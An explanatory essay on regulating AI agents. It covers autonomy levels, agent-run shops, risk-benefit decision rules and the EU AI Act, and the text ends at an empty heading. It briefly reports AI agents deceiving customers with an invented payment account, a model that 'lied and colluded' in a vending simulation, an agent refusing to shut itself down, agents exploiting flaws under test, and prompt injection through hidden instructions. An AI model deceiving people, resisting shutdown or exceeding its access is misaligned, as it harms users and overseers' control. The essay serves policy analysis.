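# Balancing risks and benefits in regulating AI models that gain agency

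## What changes when an AI model can act for itself

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights, an agent can search for a flight, compare prices, fill in the passenger's details and pay. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, in a few experiments, run shops. Many people already use agents. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

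Governments have trouble regulating agents because the freedom that makes an agent useful also makes it risky. An agent saves little time if a person must approve every step, but without any approvals that person learns of a mistake only afterwards. Much existing regulation also assumes that a human user decides whether to act on a system's output. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents, by definition, break this assumption.

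### How an agent works

The word "agent" is older than the technology, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines it broadly as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which seems to include a thermostat. In current, narrower usage, an AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes more text in reply to what it receives. The model can only write on its own, so the developer connects it to ordinary software that supplies tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed form, such as a web search or a price change, the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. This loop of planning, acting and reading the outcome continues until the model reports the task as finished, the software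 reaches a limit or a person stops it.

Memory is a weak point for AI agents. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for weeks produces far more than fits. Developers let the agent write notes and look them up later, but this works imperfectly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café managed by an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the café, suspected that this happened because the agent loses track of what it has bought once old orders drop out of its context window.

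### Five levels of autonomy

Agency is the degree to which a system can choose its own steps and act on the world, and it does not imply consciousness. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action, from autonomy, the extent to which a developer designed the agent to operate without its user. Agency in this sense depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that works through thousands of sums in the background with only a calculator has little agency but much autonomy, while one that has many tools but consults its user before each step has much agency but little autonomy. A regulator can restrict an agent's agency or its autonomy.

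Their scale grades autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate it by giving one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, the same request at every level: help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | The user is | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | Suggests search terms, summaries and code while the user does the research | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request |
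| 2 | a collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes the reading, while the user keeps the data analysis | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | a consultant | Leads the work and asks the user which literature to pursue | Comment, pause and request changes |
| 4 | an approver | Works alone, stopping for passwords and for sign-off on consequential steps | Approve or reject |
| 5 | an observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the log and switch the agent off |

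Since the model and tools never change, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. If they are right, regulators can limit an agent to level 3 even if it is capable of level 5. Commercial pressure, however, favors more autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default for most individual and team plans. The agent no longer asks the user to approve each step. Instead, a classifier, a second automatic system, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic presents this as a balance between safety and users' wish not to be interrupted, but in practice it moves a large number of people up the autonomy scale at once.

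Other scales sometimes use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes one scale that grades systems by the breadth of tasks they automate and another, by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user. The compendium also notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without human help, then adding help each round until it passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needs determines its level. This method seems to miss about the worst kind of agent for a regulator to under-rate, an incompetent one that never consults anybody. Such an agent would fail the early rounds and so get a low level, although it acts entirely alone.

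### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* combined all these parts. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set prices and reordered when supplies ran low. It could also search the web, keep notes, message customers on the office chat system and email Andon staff for help with physical tasks.

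The agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told buyers to pay into an account that it had invented. Around the end of March, it also wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected, it tried to email company security. Anthropic could not determine what had caused this behavior.

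By December the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, credits newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. A requirement that the agent check prices and delivery dates before quoting them helped as much as anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which should concern anyone who plans to use one agent to supervise another.

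The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a fixed-price contract for onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the system lost more than $1,000 in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and gave away a PlayStation 5. Later reports are more favourable. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the machine had come to run so well that it was "a bit boring". In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of about $15,500.

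Bigger businesses have done less well. The Stockholm café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, including setup costs. Andon Labs also gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had made sales but no profit by August 2026.

Project Vend is better evidence of how AI agents fail than of how often they fail. It had no comparison case, such as the same refrigerator run by a human manager, and many of the customers were trying to break the system. Anthropic also concedes that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

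### The risks that agency adds

An agent acts on its own errors and builds later steps on them, whereas a chatbot's error has no effect until somebody acts on it. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert assessment from February 2026, notes that it is harder for people to intervene before an agent's failure causes harm, and that current techniques do not reduce failure rates enough for high-stakes uses. Most of what agents do is less risky. When Anthropic examined activity on its own platform, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. But nearly half of all tool use was software engineering, where people can test work and undo it. In payments or medicine, more of the same agents' actions would be hard to check or undo.

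People can also misuse an agent that works as intended. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80 to 90% of the attack by itself (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*).

Outsiders can manipulate an agent by persuading it, as happened to the vending machine, or by hiding instructions in a document it will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent may also deceive others because doing so serves its goal. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) reproduces a TechCrunch post saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded" to finish first in Andon's vending simulation in July 2026. The simulation had no real victims, but the pursuit of profit led the model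 to act dishonestly.

Privacy suffers because an agent needs access to personal information to be useful. To book a medical appointment, it may need a calendar, an insurance number and a password. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about agents that work across a person's private and professional life, where information that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another. Feng and colleagues add that more autonomous agents give attackers more openings. Both arguments rest more on how agents work than on counts of people harmed.

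When harm occurs, it may be unclear who should answer for it, because the provider builds and supplies the system, the deployer uses it, and other firms may have supplied the model or the tools. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. At Luna's shop, an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. After staff at Andon Labs told it to search its notes, Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Responsibility was clear in this case because Andon Labs formally employs every worker and had accepted the role of employer, which nothing in the technology required it to do.

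Unequal access to capable agents is the most cleanly measured of these risks. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, with $100 each to spend and no human approval of any deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so the people who did worse seem not to have noticed. The group was small and self-selected, and the stakes were low, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the price gap to anything other than the models.

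There are more forecasts than findings about job losses from AI. Petersson gave Lichtenberg his guesses for how far off the full replacement of workers was: zero years for a vending business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart, and five for health care. He runs a company that builds AI-operated businesses.

Loss of human control ranges from an approver who clicks "yes" without reading to an agent that will not stop. Before a conference in June 2026, an employee of *Fortune* magazine asked Andon's purchasing agent to terminate itself and return control to a human, and it refused. The same agent had also rejected a forged letter of authorisation, and it is difficult to tell whether an agent is resisting an impostor or its rightful owner. The February assessment found that existing systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control, but it came before the summer's break-ins by agents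 under test.

Nobody has a reliable rate for most of these harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that incidents involving misuse and user safety are increasing, and that the field generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. This makes the known cases a poor guide to the total number.

### The benefits, and how well anyone has measured them

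Saved time is the benefit with the most evidence, but that evidence conflicts. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) brings together several studies of programmers. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm, access to AI tools raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among the less experienced. In a randomised trial of 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well, AI tools made them 19% slower, though they had expected to be 20 to 24% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and later agents are far more capable, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed remains relevant because surveys of satisfied users are still a common form of evidence for benefit.

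*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised customer service experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Of 647 workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while the other 345 dealt with every chat themselves. In standard chats, average length fell by 16.8% and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but their ratings dropped by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. A regulator would see a gain if it counted solved problems, but would hesitate if it counted satisfied customers.

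The experiment also tested the usual safeguard, a human who can take over. Wang and colleagues matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone. When software detected a technical problem beyond the agent's ability and called in a worker, ratings stayed about the same, though chats took 19.1% longer. When it called in a worker only after the customer had become frustrated, chats took 40.8% longer and ratings fell by 0.928 points. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier, ratings fell by 0.524 points. Human intervention evidently helps much less when it comes late. These figures come from a 2024 system that was eligible for about 6% of chats, and only 17% of chats received a rating.

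Better access to services is a plausible benefit with some indirect support. Because the agent handled easy cases, the Alibaba workers gave more attention to the unusual ones it could not take, and ratings for those rose slightly, by 0.091 points. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent to trade on their behalf. Few people could afford to hire a person to do this for something like a second-hand bicycle.

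In principle, there is a strong case for letting AI agents act for disabled people. Someone who cannot see a screen well or use a mouse for long could leave all the forms and menus to an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates records and organises calendars. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The score shows that the agent can do this kind of work, but trials with disabled users are needed to find out whether they gain independence from it or a helper that fails on about a quarter of such tasks.

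Research is another natural use, since much of it consists of searching, computing and drafting. OpenAI lists scientific data analysis and plotting among the same agent's abilities. The time saved on these steps is easy to observe, but the public benefit depends on the results of the research, and their value may take years to assess.

### Why one permission feeds both sides

Suppose a woman who is losing her sight gives an agent access to her bank account. If it can only read the account, it can tell her the balance and warn her of a bill. If it can also make payments, it can pay the rent while she is in hospital and move money in time to avoid an overdraft charge. But it can also pay a forged invoice, pay a genuine one twice because the first payment has dropped out of its context window, or send her savings to a thief who has hidden an instruction in an email. The bank cannot prevent these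 harms by withholding a separate permission, because the agent needs the same permission to pay the rent. Requiring her to approve each payment would stop most of the thefts, but the agent could then no longer handle her payments for her while she is in hospital.

Some safeguards reduce harm by more than they reduce an agent's benefits. A list of approved payees, for example, would block most of the thefts while letting the agent pay the rent. In the second phase of Project Vend, mandatory price checks made the agent less reckless and the shop more profitable. Anthropic also withheld direct access to payments so that a human saw every purchase first, and the business still improved. Limits that interfere with an agent's purpose are harder for regulators to judge, and there are several formal rules for weighing gain against harm in those cases.

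### Tiers and principles

Regulators can write such limits into law in two broad ways. Risk-tiered regulation sorts systems into classes of risk and attaches heavier duties to the higher classes, as the European Union's AI Act does. Liu and colleagues have designed a version for organisations that build their own agents: levels 1 and 2 on the scale of Feng and colleagues point to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium and level 5 to high. They then score up to twelve features, such as whether an action is reversible and how many systems the agent can reach. One high score puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a single dangerous power. An agent with full authority to execute transactions would be in the top tier however closely its owner watched it. Under a tiered system, a firm knows its duties in advance, provided that someone has foreseen what the agent will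 do. Principle-based regulation states broad aims, such as fairness or safety, and leaves regulators and firms to apply them case by case. Firms are less certain what the aims require of them, but this approach copes better with unforeseen uses. A duty to treat workers fairly, for instance, would apply to Luna's shop even if no legislator had imagined an AI manager.

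## Five ways of weighing risk against benefit

Regulators can use several rules to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks, and these can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts. The rules differ most over harms that are very large, unlikely and hard to measure.

This section applies all five rules to one invented example with fictional figures. A company wants to offer a shopping agent to one million people in Britain. The agent compares prices, switches phone and energy contracts, and pays from the user's own account. The gains are plausible. Cass Sunstein (2025), a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI "choice engines" of this sort could help consumers overcome poor information and their own biases while leaving them free to choose. Each user gains £60 a year on average. Each year 0.5% of users suffer an error that costs them £400, such as a cancelled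 insurance policy. There is also a yearly probability, q, of a disaster costing £10 billion, in which an attacker's hidden instruction makes many copies of the agent act against their users at once and the damage spreads to banks and shops.

### Expected net benefit

Economists usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A million gains of £60 make £60m, and 5,000 errors of £400 take away £2m. With the disaster included, the expected net benefit per year is

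£58m − £10,000m × q

This is positive as long as q stays below 0.58%, or about one disaster in 170 years.

The regulator could also require the user to approve every payment. Suppose that this cuts the benefit by a fifth, because busy people miss offers, and the chance of disaster by nine tenths, because most people would notice a payment to a stranger. The small errors remain as common as before, since people approve those too. The expected net benefit becomes

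£46m − £1,000m × q

The two options are equal when £12m = £9,000m × q, so q is about 0.13%. Above that level, approval is worth its cost. Above 4.6%, even the supervised agent does more harm than good, and the regulator should refuse it.

| Yearly chance of disaster (q) | Agent pays freely | User approves payments | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | £53m | £45.5m | £0 | Agent pays freely |
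| 0.5% | £8m | £41m | £0 | Approval |
| 3% | −£242m | £16m | £0 | Approval |
| 6% | −£542m | −£14m | £0 | Refusal |

The arithmetic thus produces three tiers of regulation. A regulator who asked only whether the free agent's benefits exceed its risks would allow it at 0.5% and give up £33m a year. The tiers also change with the size of the benefit. If each user gained £600, requiring approval would be worthwhile only above about 1.3%, and refusal would be right only above about 48%. Risk-tiered laws like the EU's AI Act leave less room for this adjustment.

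The decision depends on q, which nobody can measure well. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why, using the extreme case of human extinction. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts. Neither is possible for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with training in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. The experts' high-end estimates were at least a hundred times the superforecasters' low-end estimates. If forecasts for the shopping agent also varied a hundredfold, from 0.05% to 5%, different forecasts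 would support each of the three decisions.

Track records are little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both report the true probability, except that the second never reports less than 1%. Under a standard scoring method, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts. Yet the second forecaster's 1% minimum would put every harmless shopping agent in the approval tier.

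An attack on shopping agents has more precedent than extinction, since card fraud and bank outages give some idea of how payment systems fail. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that even for extinction, forecasters can split the event into stages, look for precedents for each and multiply the probabilities. For the shopping agent, one might guess a 20% chance per year that attackers find an instruction that works, a 10% chance that it spreads before anybody notices, and a 10% chance that the banks then fail to stop the payments, which gives 0.2% per year. If every guess is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.025% or as high as 1.6%. The exercise rules out refusal but does not settle whether to require approval.

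Sometimes a rough range is enough to make a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis for such cases. A regulation that costs $100m should go ahead if its benefits lie somewhere between $150m and $5bn, even when nobody can say where. Likewise, if analysts can say only that q is between 0.2% and 4%, approval is the best choice across that whole range. Leaving the disaster out because nobody can quantify it would be worse. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that this could seriously skew the analysis. Here, it would mean setting q at zero, and the unsupervised agent would come out ahead by £12m a year.

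### Precaution

When a regulator cannot estimate even a range, it may turn to the precautionary principle, which supports action before a harm is certain. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the principle often shifts the burden of proof to those who want to pursue a risky activity, who must first show that it is safe. The shopping company would have to show that q is low, and since it cannot, a strict version of the principle amounts to a ban.

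International law contains a milder version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason for states to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given aim, so a regulator can adopt it without proving that the aim is worth the cost. Requiring approval of payments would qualify if no cheaper measure reduced the danger as much.

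Sunstein examines a more exact form of precaution, the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considers the rule under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to choose B.

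A regulator who followed maximin would refuse the shopping agent and, oddly, rank the supervised version below the free one. In the worst year, the supervised agent leaves society £9,954m worse off and the free agent £9,942m, while refusal causes no loss. Requiring approval makes the disaster ten times rarer but no smaller. A cap that held the total loss to £200 per user would do much better because it would shrink the worst case to £200m. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, maximin favours limits on an agent's agency, but not limits on its autonomy that only make disaster less likely.

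Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein considers this a mistake, because the objection presupposes probabilities that the chooser does not have. Milton Friedman held that people can be treated as if they always assign probabilities, since their choices imply them. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty.

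He takes the cost of precaution more seriously. Following John Rawls and Gardiner, he finds maximin most reasonable where the chooser cares little about any gain above a safe minimum, which is rarely true of regulators. A society that spent heavily to remove one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to deal with a lesser but still terrible event that had a 90% chance of happening. His earlier article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad one for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being.

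Sunstein himself advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one gives up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions even when they know nothing about the probabilities. Approval costs the shopping agent's users £12 a year each, which seems reasonable for making a £10 billion disaster ten times rarer, even if q is unknown. Refusal would cost them another £46, which is harder to defend, although they would lose only money. Lives might depend on a medical agent, and Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety.

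The main objection to precaution is that it gives up those gains. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports, Sunstein suspects that its supporters are influenced by loss aversion, the tendency to hate losses more than one enjoys gains. This draws their attention to a new risk and away from the benefits that controls would sacrifice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* offers the reply that counting the possible harms properly can favour caution when AI is closely connected with other systems, because failures can then cascade and reinforce themselves. The shopping agent is connected in this way, with a million copies of one model attached to a million bank accounts.

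Tokson goes further and argues that, under maximin, meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting. He also relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. These two arguments are in tension. If the 10% estimate is reliable enough to use, an ordinary expected-value calculation already justifies strong action without maximin. If it isn't reliable enough, it shouldn't make anyone more worried.

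### Proportionality

Human rights law starts from the other end, with the harm that the regulator's own measure does. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out the test that Lord Reed gave in *Bank Mellat*, a case in which the British Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order telling financial institutions not to deal with an Iranian bank. A court asks four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
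2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the severity of the measure's effects on people's rights outweigh its likely benefit?

The government has to persuade the court on each point, as Lord Leggatt noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Under strict precaution, the company would carry that burden.

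Suppose that a British regulator bans the shopping agent, and the company convinces a court that the ban interferes with its right to enjoy its business assets. Preventing a £10 billion disaster is clearly an important enough aim. The ban is also rationally connected to that aim, since it only has to further it logically. But the ban may well fail on the third question, because approval of payments would remove nine tenths of the danger and leave the company in business. To defend the ban, the regulator would have to show why the remaining tenth is unacceptable, which again raises the problem of measuring q.

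If the regulator had required approval instead, the company might propose approval only for payments to new recipients. But courts limit how far they search for milder measures. Lord Reed quoted the American judge Harry Blackmun's observation that any judge with some imagination can think of something slightly less drastic in almost any situation. The case would then probably depend on the fourth question, where £12 a year per user is easy to defend.

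Regulators can use the same reasoning to decide how much testing to demand. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU's version, whose steps are suitability, necessity and balancing, to the tests that providers of the most advanced models must carry out. According to a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026), a suitable test gives enough information about a specific risk. Trying to fool the shopping agent with hidden instructions would meet that standard, but a general knowledge exam would not.

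The test's results are much harder to predict than its steps suggest. The whole court in *Bank Mellat* approved Lord Reed's wording but split over how to apply it, with Lord Reed in dissent. Judges may also defer to ministers. In *Shvidler*, four of the five judges upheld a worldwide freeze on the assets of a businessman whom nobody had accused of a crime. They gave ministers wide latitude on all four questions because the sanctions were a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government that presented AI agents as a threat to national security might hope for similar deference.

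Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) argues in the majority's defence that the judges gave weight to the ministers' views but still made their own assessment. Even a deferential court makes officials explain what a measure is for and why a milder one would not be enough, which an expected-benefit calculation does not require.

### Comparison with the status quo

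A simpler rule is to allow an agent if it does no worse than whatever people use now, much as regulators of self-driving cars compare them with human drivers. A regulator could compare the shopping agent with the same million people shopping for themselves. If 0.8% of them make a £400 mistake each year, the agent's 0.5% error rate means 3,000 fewer mistakes, and the £2m loss in the earlier sum becomes a £1.2m saving. The regulator could estimate both error rates, unlike q, from surveys and complaints within a year or two.

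Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument about computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that free automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and knew their own systems better, so security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to ask what language models add to these existing tools before restricting the models, and to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For the shopping agent, that might mean banks delaying large transfers to new accounts, which would hinder thieves whether or not they used AI.

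The comparison does not work for harms that have no precedent. Shopping agents could all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, which a million people shopping separately would not do. The comparison with older security tools is also imperfect, because a scanner reports a flaw to the person who runs it, while an agent can go on to exploit the flaw. Agents under test did this in the summer of 2026, shortly after Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition may be painful. They recall that 15-year-olds were once able to take down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools and hospitals to be at real risk.

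A regulator can partly fix the rule by holding the agent to the standard of other systems that fail all at once, such as card networks. But the result then depends heavily on what the agent is compared with. It may look safe compared with a tired person shopping at midnight, but risky compared with a price comparison website, which cannot spend anyone's money.

### Rights as limits

Under any rule that adds up gains and losses, a large enough benefit can excuse almost any harm. In his dissent in *Shvidler*, Lord Leggatt accepted cost-benefit analysis as a way to judge what serves the community overall, but rejected it as a way of thinking about rights. He argued that there is no common measure for weighing public benefits against a wrong done to one person, and that rights exist to limit what the community may do to an individual for its own advantage. The harm in that case fell heavily on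 a few people, including Shvidler's two youngest children, who lost their school places in the middle of the year.

If the shopping agent could raise the average gain from £60 to £90 by secretly reading its users' private messages to learn what they plan to buy, the expected benefit would rise by £30m a year. A regulator who treats privacy as a limit would forbid this even if the average gain rose to £900. The same regulator could tolerate the £400 errors, because an error that befalls a user who knowingly accepted a small risk, and who can complain and get redress, is bad luck but arguably not a violation of rights.

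Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid too much, since almost every useful activity, such as driving a delivery van, puts somebody at some risk without their agreement. Lord Leggatt himself would allow an interference with a right if it is just, given its impact and the reasons for it. Public Law for Everyone questions how far this differs in practice from the "fair balance" that the majority looked for, since nothing suggests that the majority put a monetary value on either side. The case does not settle the matter. Lord Leggatt dismissed the government's predictions as "armchair theories" and found no rational connection between the freeze and its aim, so he did not need to reach the fourth question.

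The rule still limits which reasons a regulator may count. A million savings of £60 do not add up to a reason to read one person's private messages, but a credible threat to somebody's life might be one. A regulator can accept this without believing that rights have infinite weight.

### What the sum leaves out

A total of £58m can be very unequally distributed. The 5,000 users who suffer an error end the year £340 worse off, even after their £60 gain. A duty to refund them would cost £2 per user and leave the total unchanged, so a regulator who looks only at the total has no reason to impose it. Many people would want refunds to be required. Sunstein cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods and services. Most wanted the highest possible average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum.

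The disaster raises a harder question of fairness. If its cost fell on 50 million people who had never used the agent, each would lose £200, and they would have carried the risk so that a million others could save £60 a year. They would have had no choice, whereas the users at least accepted the terms, although they could not have known q because the company does not know it either.

Regulation also burdens people who have not agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify its restrictions to the people who lose by them, especially when the burdens fall unevenly, and that a forecaster's guess is not a justification. In their view, a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large part of existing law. His objection seems right, but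 a regulator still has to explain why it chose one value of q over another.

Some losses are also permanent, which a total in pounds does not show. Restoring a customer's bank balance does not bring back a small shop that went bankrupt in the meantime. Where a harm is irreversible, there is a case for erring on the side of refusal, because the regulator can lift a ban later. But refusal can also do permanent damage. Sunstein gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example of how delay in regulating can lead to many deaths, and delay in approving a useful technology can do the same.

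If a decision is hard to undo, it may be better to learn more before making it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this in an economic model. In the model, taxing the harm that an AI system may cause does not produce the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The regulator does better by first choosing whether to release the system immediately or test it in a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial under limited conditions. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it.

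For the shopping agent, such knowledge could be very valuable. Suppose the regulator thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9%. At the average, 4.55%, the supervised agent is worth only £0.5m a year. If a trial could reveal the true figure, the regulator would let the agent act without approval if q were 0.1%, for a gain of £48m a year, and refuse to release it if q were 9%. The average gain would be £24m a year, £23.5m more than the regulator could expect without knowing q.

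The trial would have to test the agent actively, because the regulator would learn little from a year without a disaster. Even if a dangerous agent had a 9% chance of causing a disaster each year, one quiet year of full use would lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that the agent is dangerous only from 50% to about 48%. The regulator would learn far more by having experts attack the agent and counting how often they get it to pay them.

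## The EU AI Act: tiers of risk set by intended use

The European Union's AI Act assigns AI systems to tiers of risk mainly by the use their providers intend. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and will apply in full from August 2028. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, it binds any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so American makers of agents must comply too. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and the final text does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this omission deliberate. In their view, legislators defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need rewriting each time the technology changed.

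Legislators mostly weighed benefits against risks in advance, for whole classes of use. No official compares a particular agent's potential benefits with its potential harms before it goes on sale.

### The tiers and their dates

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. There are two kinds of high-risk systems, and the rules for each take effect on different dates.

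| Tier | What it covers | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Nine practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Sale and use are illegal, with narrow exceptions | February 2025; the newest ban, 2 December 2026 |
| High risk: listed uses | Certain uses in eight areas, such as hiring and credit scoring | Providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 |
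| High risk: products | AI safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and toys | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Systems that deal with people or generate content | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | No duties of this kind | – |

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed both dates. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in member states' arrangements for supervising and certifying systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver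 the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, each provider must work out alone how much testing or oversight is enough.

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives many worked examples. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, still expect them to influence what regulators enforce. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification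 of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December.

### The models underneath

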